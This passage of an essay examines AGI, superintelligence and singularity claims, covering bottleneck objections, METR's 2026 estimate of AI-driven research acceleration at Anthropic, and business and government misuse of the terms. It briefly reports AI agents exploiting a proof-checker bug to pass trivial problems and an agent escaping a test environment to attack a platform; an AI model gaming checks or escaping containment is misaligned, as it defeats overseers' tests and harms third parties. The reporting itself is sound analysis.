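Thorstad anticipates this sort of reply and says that the problem is difficult no matter who works on it. That's true, but the outcome depends on whether the difficulty or the research effort grows faster. An eighteenfold fall over 43 years is about 7 percent a year, far less than a tenfold annual rise. However, AI research may be getting harder much faster than chip research did, and Genewein and colleagues concede that their reply covers only the thinking. Artificial researchers would still have to run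 experiments and wait for the results.

That waiting is an example of Thorstad's next objection, which is about bottlenecks. If a share p of some process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When p is 0.9 and s is 100, the result is about 9. Even if s were infinite, the result would be only 10. A single step that is hard to speed up, such as building a chip factory, can therefore limit the whole loop.

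This rules out infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. The share p can also change. Genewein and colleagues suggest that better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

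But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so if the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a better measure and explain why an increase in it would make machines better designers. That request is fair, but his own argument also needs an agreed measure.

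Thorstad's objections are strongest against the fastest scenarios, such as one of Bostrom's models, in which machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. They are weaker against Chalmers's conclusion. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But twenty years is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allows, although Thorstad would also want an explanation for ten doublings in a row. One can consistently doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still expect superintelligence.

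### Four paths from AGI to superintelligence

Machines that design better machines are one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe, along with scaling, new paradigms and collectives. All four could operate at once, and progress on one could help the others.

**Scaling** means using the same methods with more computing power, larger models and more data, which has often improved performance predictably. Computing also gets cheaper, and by a conservative estimate the cost of running a given AI job falls by three-quarters every year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

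The "data wall" could slow progress, because high-quality text for training may run out later this decade. Models can produce some of their own data, for instance by practising in simulations or by working on a problem for a long time and then learning from the answer. Limited supplies of money, chips and energy could also slow progress. Even companies with enough chips lose much of their computing power because moving data between chips takes time. The greatest uncertainty is how much ability each increase in scale will add.

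**A new paradigm** would be a different way of building AI. Genewein and colleagues consider letting a model keep learning after its training ends an extension of current methods, but think a move to brain-like chips might be a new paradigm. Such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast.

An "abstraction barrier" may slow the step from AGI to superintelligence. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, and people who started with that knowledge took more than two centuries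 to develop the theory. But if the barrier exists, machines would have to find new concepts by observing the world and testing their ideas, which takes time however fast they think.

**A collective** of many AGIs could be superintelligent even if none of its members were. Human companies need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at a time. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at the same time, so a fully automated company might grow very large without becoming slow. The main doubt is how much near-identical systems gain from working together. One persuasive agent can also convince the others of something false.

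Recursive improvement can come from better designs, better training data, or AIs that divide up work more efficiently and use the savings to run more AIs. Apart from slow experiments, the main thing slowing it down is what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. To improve, a system needs a reliable way to tell better results from worse ones, and people can't easily provide this once the system is better than they are.

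In a 2026 study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A self-improvement loop with a faulty checker could likewise raise its scores without becoming more capable.

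AGI would stall at human level only if all four paths failed. That is more likely than it sounds, because the failures wouldn't be independent. A shortage of chips or electricity would affect every path, and so would a decision to stop.

Chalmers thought such a decision was the most likely reason his argument would fail. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not prevent human-level AI, because another country might then build it first. Companies face the same pressure from each other. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to improve its models more slowly. At the time, outside researchers were at Anthropic measuring how much the company was speeding up.

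### What the measurements of 2026 show

The researchers came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

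The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
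| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in progress. METR guesses that AI's own help accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2.

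Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence its researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's figures have different weaknesses. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures Claude's share of the work rather than any gain in speed, and Claude could lead a project that would have gone just as fast without it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an employee survey of model use in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence,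 partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not claim to have observed a large enough speed-up from its current models.

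METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

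This evidence strongly suggests that recursive improvement has begun, at least in a weak form. AI is helping one company build better AI faster, and even the lowest of METR's estimates is above 1. The same evidence gives much weaker support for an intelligence explosion. If an index that rose by 10 points a year now rises by 19, its graph is a steeper straight line. In an explosion the rate would have to keep rising, with each new model adding at least as much speed as the one before. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the sustained growth that Thorstad doubts would have to last much longer.

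A bottleneck could appear inside the laboratory too. Thomas Kwa of METR argues, though some of his colleagues disagree, that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work can't keep up. If coding took half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would at most double what the researcher got done.

METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear whether the same acceleration applies to messier work, such as running an organisation or deciding which research question is worth asking. This matters for Chalmers's argument, which requires the capacity that improves itself to be correlated with the capacities people care about.

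Identifying a technological singularity would require a different kind of evidence. The index measures Anthropic's models, and it would be the same whether they were transforming daily life or unused.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Genewein and colleagues summarise this as the view that AI will have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and at a pace societies can adapt to.

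Medicine shows why this is plausible. Suppose a company released a model that diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor. Hospitals would have to test it on their own patients, connect it to their records and train their staff, while lawyers and insurers worked out who was responsible for its mistakes. An even better model a month later would not shorten any of these steps, and might lengthen them if the testing had to start again. The best model's ability could double several times before most patients noticed a difference.

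AI spreads more easily than most earlier technologies because it runs on computers and phones that people already own, and its falling cost also helps. Genewein and colleagues expect a "cognitive industrialization", in which the mental work AI can do today becomes a cheap commodity even if the best models stop improving. They think a series of large changes may be more likely than a single jump when AGI arrives.

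The normal-technology view seems strongest for fields with slow institutions and serious consequences for mistakes, such as medicine, law and construction. It's weakest for AI research, because a laboratory can use a new model the day it finishes training, without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. Recursive improvement could therefore run at full speed in a few companies while the rest of the economy was still adopting models from three years earlier.

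If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, superintelligence could exist for years before a singularity. Their view is a reason to doubt that very capable machines would suddenly transform human life, and someone could accept it while agreeing with every premise in Chalmers's argument.

### How short the gap might be

The difference between AGI and superintelligence might matter only briefly. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models are much better at some tasks than at others.

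An artificial general intelligence could also read several books in seconds, run in as many copies as the available computers allowed, and pass on what one copy had learned to all the others. Its owner could assign thousands of copies to AI research on the first day. If that doubled the pace of research, four years of work would take two. Chalmers allowed decades for each step above human level, but thought that "within years" would not be an unreasonable estimate either.

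But superintelligence has to be far better than people at virtually all tasks, not just many. When AGI and superintelligence arrive therefore depends on AI's weakest abilities. For AGI, these must reach roughly the level of a typical adult, and for superintelligence they must pass the best experts by a wide margin. Getting from one level to the other can take a long time. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from the level of an ordinary club player to beating the world champion in 1997, although no AI systems were doing research to improve them.

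The length of the gap between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence depends largely on which human ability machines acquire last. If it is learning on the job, one good solution might improve performance in almost every profession at once, and the gap could be very short. If it is judgement in matters where results take years to appear, such as steering a company through a recession, progress could be slow because nobody could tell quickly whether the machine was getting better.

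A short gap between AGI and superintelligence would, if anything, make the distinction more urgent. Experts can still check a system's work and compare it with their own while it is near human level, but they would have little time to do this if superintelligence followed within a year.

### Cases that separate the ideas

None of the steps is guaranteed, so one of these things can happen without the next. Two of the cases below draw on Chalmers. He gives brain emulation as an example of a method that may not extend beyond human level, and he also considers an explosion that starts with enhanced brains. He suspects that enhancing brains while keeping a biological core would be only a first stage, since living tissue is slow and machines would eventually overtake it. The last case assumes that people stop before then.

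| Case | Scenario | What exists | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that stalls at human level | A laboratory emulates the brain of a capable accountant. The copy can learn any job she could have learned. Better scans make it more like her but no cleverer, and the computers are too expensive to run it faster or in large numbers. | AGI | Superintelligence, a singularity |
| Superhuman ability without generality | A program forecasts storms better than any meteorologist. It can't write the warning, answer a question about it or learn to do anything else. | Narrow AI at a superhuman level | AGI, superintelligence, a singularity |
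| Superintelligence without social upheaval | A government owns a machine that outperforms whole research institutes in every field, but lets it work only on astronomy. The journals fill up with discoveries, and most people's lives go on as before. | Superintelligence | A singularity |
| A singularity reached by enhancing people | A drug makes researchers much more intelligent, and they use their new abilities to design a better one. After several rounds, they transform medicine, industry and government within a decade. By law, computers stay as narrow as a pocket calculator. | A singularity, and perhaps superintelligent people | AGI, artificial superintelligence |

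## How business writing mixes the terms, and why

Kurzweil's 2024 book repeats the dates he gave in 2005, which were 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the Singularity. But Robert B. Tucker writes in *The Singularity Is Coming Soon* that Kurzweil "steps up the Singularity's arrival timeline to 2029", so some readers of the business press probably concluded that he had brought the Singularity forward by sixteen years.

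Tucker, himself a futurist, first published the article in *Forbes*, and an innovation blog later reposted it in full. The version most likely to mislead is Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Is Coming Soon. Here’s What It May Mean*, which reproduces only the first three paragraphs. Further down in the full article, Tucker describes nanobots that would connect a person's brain to the web, and asks whether people will want them. Someone who reads only the extract will find nothing about the merger except the book's subtitle, *When We Merge with A.I.*

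The mistake begins in Tucker's first sentence, where he writes that in 2005 Kurzweil predicted machines would become smarter than humans by 2045. But in his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s", as quoted by AI Impacts. Tucker had attached the date of the Singularity to human-level AI, so when he found human-level AI dated 2029 in the new book, Kurzweil seemed to have changed his mind.

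He also calls winning at Go, passing bar exams and diagnosing cancer "chunks of the Singularity", although machines do these things without anyone merging with them. He writes that AGI will do anything a human can do, "only better", which is close to a definition of superintelligence.

Penguin's description of Kurzweil's book is more accurate, though a reader could easily lose track of the steps. In it, AI exceeds human intelligence by the end of this decade and becomes "superintelligent" in the 2030s. By 2045, people connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent, which Penguin calls "the Singularity."

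Here "this" should refer only to what happens by 2045, but a hurried reader could take it to mean the whole sequence, which starts with machines overtaking people. The summary also makes the stages look more alike than they are. It says AI will "exceed" human levels this decade, while Kurzweil's definition of AGI only requires it to match an educated person. Someone who remembered only the beginning and end of the paragraph might well write what Tucker wrote.

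A review from the Cato Institute correctly explains in a few lines that "singularity" is Kurzweil's metaphor for the merger of human and artificial intelligence, which he expects around 2045.

An article can get Kurzweil's dates right but still misdefine the singularity. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, published in *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger. But he opens by defining the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, which on those dates would come soon after 2029. He later describes Kurzweil's version as an "unmistakable break" that makes progress impossible to predict. That description is much closer to Vinge's view, since Kurzweil expects smooth exponential growth.

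The same article quotes a consultant, Brian Jackson, who gives "singularity" another meaning. He was discussing an OpenAI agent that had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jackson said that a singularity would involve losing control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. He is right that the incident doesn't show a singularity has begun. But loss of control is a separate matter, because technology could transform human life within a decade while every machine did exactly what its owners wanted.

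### What the companies mean

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used "singularity" to mean something gradual. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that it "happens bit by bit", as each new wonder becomes routine and then expected by everyone. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that in other ways the decade would be wildly different from any before it. Of Yudkowsky's three schools, this is closest to accelerating change. Altman also mentioned merging with machines, but only as something that some people will probably choose.

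His first sentence doesn't fit this picture of gradual change. "We are past the event horizon" uses the standard image for Vinge's idea that nobody can see beyond a certain point, yet Altman then forecasts new insights from AI in 2026, capable robots in 2027 and much else up to 2035. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, calls the essay self-contradictory and complains that it never defines the term. Both complaints seem fair. In July 2026 Altman made the contradiction worse by telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and "this is the moment", since a gradual change has no such moment.

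Altman uses "superintelligence" more conventionally, for something he says humanity is close to building. But he also suggests that ChatGPT already has more power than any individual in history, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. That kind of power is influence rather than intelligence, and an electricity grid has it too.

Elon Musk uses "singularity" to mean a point of no return. LaPresse (2026) reports that in January 2026, as his AI company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon. Vinge compared the future to a black hole because nobody could see into it, while Musk's point is that nobody can get back out. These are different claims, because a change that can't be reversed may still have a predictable outcome.

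Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Musk again in the summer: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first statement is true but doesn't support the second, since pocket calculators were already superhuman at arithmetic decades ago. Musk also announced the Singularity while still waiting for AGI, which is an unusual order. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when it didn't come he moved the date to 2026, according to Electrek (2026), a news site that is very critical of him. A point of no return could in theory come before AGI, but for Good and Vinge the change begins with a mind that surpasses people.

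Mark Zuckerberg never defines "superintelligence" in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter of July 2025. At first he seems to mean something like Bostrom's superintelligence, because he writes of systems that improve themselves and of discoveries nobody can imagine today. Within a few paragraphs, he is using the word for a product. He says everyone will have "a personal superintelligence" that helps them reach their goals, have adventures and be a better friend, probably through a pair of glasses that sees and hears what they do. A good assistant could do all of this without being better than a human expert at anything.

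By 2026, business writing almost always used "superintelligence" to mean a product rather than the original idea. South (2026), in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*, quotes Zuckerberg's opening statement to investors on the first quarter's results: "We're on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people." He said he meant agents that understand a person's goals and work on them day and night. As evidence of progress, he said Meta's new model, Muse Spark, had raised sessions per user by a double-digit percentage. This shows that people are using the assistant more, but not how its abilities compare with anyone's.

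Microsoft's definitions are the best of the group. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as performance far beyond that. He says Microsoft is not trying to build superintelligence in that sense. Its "humanist superintelligence" will "tend towards the domain specific", because he thinks limited systems will be easier to control.

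Suleyman's main example is a diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of the difficult cases published in a medical journal. He says human doctors solve about 20 percent at best. In Bostrom's terms, the system is a domain-specific superintelligence, and it belongs in the narrow column of the grid of generality and level. Even Suleyman uses the term a little inconsistently. He promises "medical superintelligence" within a few years but describes it as "expert level performance" across diagnostics, which would not be superintelligence by his own definition.

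In the press, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) made a different mistake by presenting the plan as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. Suleyman had written that his team rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", and a set of medical and energy systems would not amount to AGI anyway. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) more accurately describes Microsoft's choice of words as mostly about the "roadmap of a specific product".

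Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is the only one of the five to give a figure. In 2024 he predicted artificial superintelligence "10,000 times smarter" than the most intelligent person alive, according to Fortune (2024). CoinGeek reports from the same meeting that he expected AGI to be about ten times smarter than humans. Unlike most executives, Son keeps the two ideas in the usual order and far apart. But nobody has a unit for either number, and his AGI is already well above human level.

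Son's aims are commercial as well as scientific. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) reports that he wants SoftBank to dominate the field within ten years, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominate theirs. In June 2026 he told shareholders he would pursue superintelligence throughout his seventies and raise the company's net asset value fourteenfold in 16 years. Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) describes his goal as AI "which surpasses human intelligence". It omits the factor of 10,000, so a reader can't tell whether Son wants a machine slightly better than people or one vastly better.

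### Why the terms run together

The ideas have common origins. Good's 1965 paper described both a machine far beyond any human and a runaway process that would follow from it, and Vinge put such a mind at the centre of his Singularity. Goertzel, a pioneer among the researchers who took up the term "AGI", told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and that he and others assumed AGI would go on to become superintelligence.

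Scholars mix up these related terms too. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. They define each one to fix this, but their ultraintelligence is a fourth kind of machine, one that surpasses all human intelligence and can also redesign itself. Good treated the ability to redesign itself as a consequence, not as part of the definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also write that Bostrom merely replaced Good's word with "superintelligence". If so, the two can't be separate stages.

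The terms turn up in the same articles because they share common origins. Those origins explain the confusion of 2025 and 2026 less well, because they are decades old and specialists such as Genewein and colleagues, whose ideas have the same origins, still distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

Diagrams that show narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as rungs of one ladder may also add to the confusion, because they obscure the fact that the step to AGI is mainly a matter of breadth. If systems differ only in how advanced they are, any company that builds something advanced seems to be moving towards AGI, which is how Axios described Microsoft. This explanation is plausible for cases like that one, but it can't account for a report about Meta on the website techyes, which calls superintelligence "another term for" AGI, since the ladder shows the two as separate rungs.

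A better explanation for that sentence is that many people no longer separate generality from superhuman performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser in September 2026 that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. The examples support him. Son's AGI is ten times smarter than people, and Tucker's does everything better than people do. The report on Meta defines AGI as AI that "equals or surpasses" human intelligence on a wide range of tasks, which sets no upper limit and so also covers every superintelligence.

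Some definitions of AGI don't specify how capable a system must be. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes one from Google, which describes AGI as a type of AI that "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain". Taken literally, this would include a system that failed to mimic those abilities, because it requires only the aim.

Business writers confuse generality with level of ability for an understandable reason. AI's abilities are so uneven that people will probably encounter both properties in the same machine. But this explains only the confusion between AGI and superintelligence, not the misuse of "singularity".

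Companies may also adopt a new goal as they near the old one. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggests that the world already had something close to AGI in 2025. He describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, although its Charter commits it to AGI. *Pathways to AGI* notes his growing preference for the word "superintelligence". In January 2025, Son said of AGI that "that's not the goal", and that superintelligence would come after it. More recently, OpenAI has published a lot about recursive self-improvement, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thinks is "their new AGI".

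This pattern fits OpenAI and SoftBank well. It fits Meta less well, because Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that he had no short definition of AGI, and it is hard to tell whether a goal is near without knowing what it is. The habit of changing definitions is also older than the AI boom. Musser points out that after machines learned chess and Go, people in the field used to redefine intelligence so that machines still fell short, whereas the companies now have an interest in definitions that machines can meet.

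### The AGI clause

The most direct test of whether money affects definitions is the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. For years, some of Microsoft's rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from beginning to end:

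| Date | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's own judgement, with the Charter's definition as the public one | Microsoft could sell some "pre-AGI technologies" but had no rights to AGI itself |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that an independent panel of experts had verified | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights |
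| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nothing |

The $100 billion was the total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. It is a very odd definition of AGI because it mentions neither people nor tasks. Meta made $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly by selling advertisements. At close to that rate, it will make $100 billion within two years, but nobody would call its advertising software an AGI for that reason. A machine that outperformed every scientist might not meet the definition if its owner couldn't find a way to charge for it.

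This definition of AGI makes much more sense as a contract term. Two companies that expect to disagree need a threshold that accountants can check, and accountants can't check whether a system does "most economically valuable work". Because large sums of money were at stake, the companies signed the most precise definition of AGI that anyone has signed, but it defines something other than AGI.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it might do so prematurely to get out of the partnership. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI (2025) agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI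 would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so it still had a financial reason to want early confirmation.

In February 2026 the two companies said their contractual definition had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took this to mean the clause no longer applied. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked at the launch of Astra in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

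*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it as one. The timing fits this conclusion. A year earlier, "Welcome to the AGI era" could have sounded like the start of a dispute worth billions of dollars, but by September 2026 Brockman could say it without that risk. This doesn't prove that the contract had kept OpenAI quiet, because Astra was also far better than its predecessors and might have prompted the same words anyway.

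Money is a better explanation of why the vagueness has lasted than of where it came from, because the vagueness came first. In the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, Goertzel found that talking about building thinking machines got people a reputation as "a nutcase", not an investment. Some twenty years ago, a survey had already found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI then spread as a fundraising slogan faster than anyone gave it a testable meaning, and that companies later defined it to suit their own plans. A company that expects to spend up to $145 billion in a year, as Meta does, has good reason to prefer a goal that no test can show it has missed.

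### The critics and a reply

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that the vagueness of "AGI" serves a political purpose. In their view, executives use the term to inspire awe, as they used "AI" before marketing weakened its effect, and the promise of future abundance helps these executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people needn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender recommend asking which social or political problems a speaker who promises AGI wants to hide.

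That is a good question to ask of Schmidt, but it doesn't show whether AGI is possible. Their statement that the term "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology" was also much easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now. They also mix the terms themselves. They describe believers as devoted to AGI, then say in the next sentence that the same people are working on "a superintelligence". They present Kurzweil as someone who expects a well-trained AGI to bring abundance, but don't mention his view that people themselves must become superintelligent.

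Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a more detailed account of how vagueness could help. Ordinary hype promises a product soon, and fades if the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so hardly anyone can check it now. A technology with many vague uses attracts different sorts of investor and can survive failure because its promoters can change what they promise, which they couldn't do with a narrowly defined technology such as insulin.

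Even a forecast with a date can't be clearly wrong if it doesn't define AGI, which gives some support to Belsunces Gonçalves's view. Musk predicted AGI by 2025, and Electrek counts this as a plain failure. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived by 2023, so the prediction failed only by some definitions.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) introduces the word "glosslighting" for a related trick. A company gives an everyday word such as "reasoning" a narrow technical meaning, lets the public assume the usual meaning, and falls back on the technical one when challenged. With "personal superintelligence", by contrast, the scholarly meaning is the impressive one, and the product is an everyday assistant.

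The best reply to these critics is that some executives sincerely expect only a short gap between AGI and superintelligence. Altman writes of AI doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". If he believes this, he expects the two to arrive so close together that he has little reason to distinguish them when planning for the 2030s. METR's measurements at Anthropic show that this expectation is not absurd. Altman also says that a decade ago he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it themselves, so he seems more likely to have changed his mind than to be selling a product.

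Sincerity is a reasonable defence of Altman and Son, although people often sincerely believe what they profit from believing. It doesn't justify Zuckerberg's usage, because someone who really expected a mind far beyond the best human experts within a few years would have little reason to call an assistant in a pair of glasses "superintelligence". It also doesn't excuse anyone for saying that the singularity is already here, since a short gap between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence doesn't show how much human life has changed.

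Some people have given up on "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) urges researchers to do so and collects many of the competing definitions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", which he described in a 2024 essay as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That is well above human level, so his term still mixes generality with superhuman performance. But he did say whom the AI would outperform and roughly at what, which makes his claim easier to check than most claims about AGI.

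### How common the confusion is

Nobody seems to have counted how often writers confuse these terms. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane write that it happens "often" but give no figure. *Shared (Mis)Understandings* looks for common themes in US congressional hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, but does not count confusions of the terms. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares the rhetoric of just two essays, one by Altman and one by Amodei. Such close reading can show how a writer persuades, but it can't show whether other writers do the same.

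Researchers could count how often business writing mixes the terms without much difficulty. They could take a random sample of business articles from each of the past ten years and have two people independently mark what each use of "AGI", "superintelligence" or "singularity" refers to. Frequent disagreement between the two readers would also be evidence that the usage is unclear. Without such a study, Agüera y Arcas's remark that the fusion of generality and level is recent is an expert's impression, and any ranking of the causes is also an impression.

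### Repairing a sentence

A clear claim about future AI specifies the system, the people it will match or beat, the tasks and the date. Tucker's sentence about Kurzweil moving the Singularity to 2029 has only the date, which belongs to something else. Kurzweil has supplied the rest, so the sentence is easy to rewrite:

Kurzweil still expects that by 2029 a single AI system will be able to do any cognitive task an educated person can, and that by 2045 people will have made themselves millions of times more intelligent by merging with machines.

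Zuckerberg's promise to investors is harder to restate precisely. He promises an AI agent that works towards its user's goals, and says billions of people will have one. But he doesn't specify, in either his letter or his explanation to investors, whom the agent will outperform, at which tasks or by what date.

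## The renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's official name for AI. The name applies to all AI, regardless of quality, whereas Zuckerberg reserves "superintelligence" for a product he considers unusually good.

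### What the order requires

Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of the change, quotes a stricter clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting".

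The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, and that agencies have to comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law". The order sets no deadline, so an agency whose website still says "AI" has not yet broken any rule.

The name "super intelligence" went from proposal to policy in about a week. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump first proposed it in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Keeping the old name was not an option in the poll, and the order mentions no other consultation.

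### Why a spam filter qualifies

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress enacted that section on 1 January 2021 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

The section describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It adds that such systems take in information about their surroundings, automatically turn it into models, and use the models to work out what to do.

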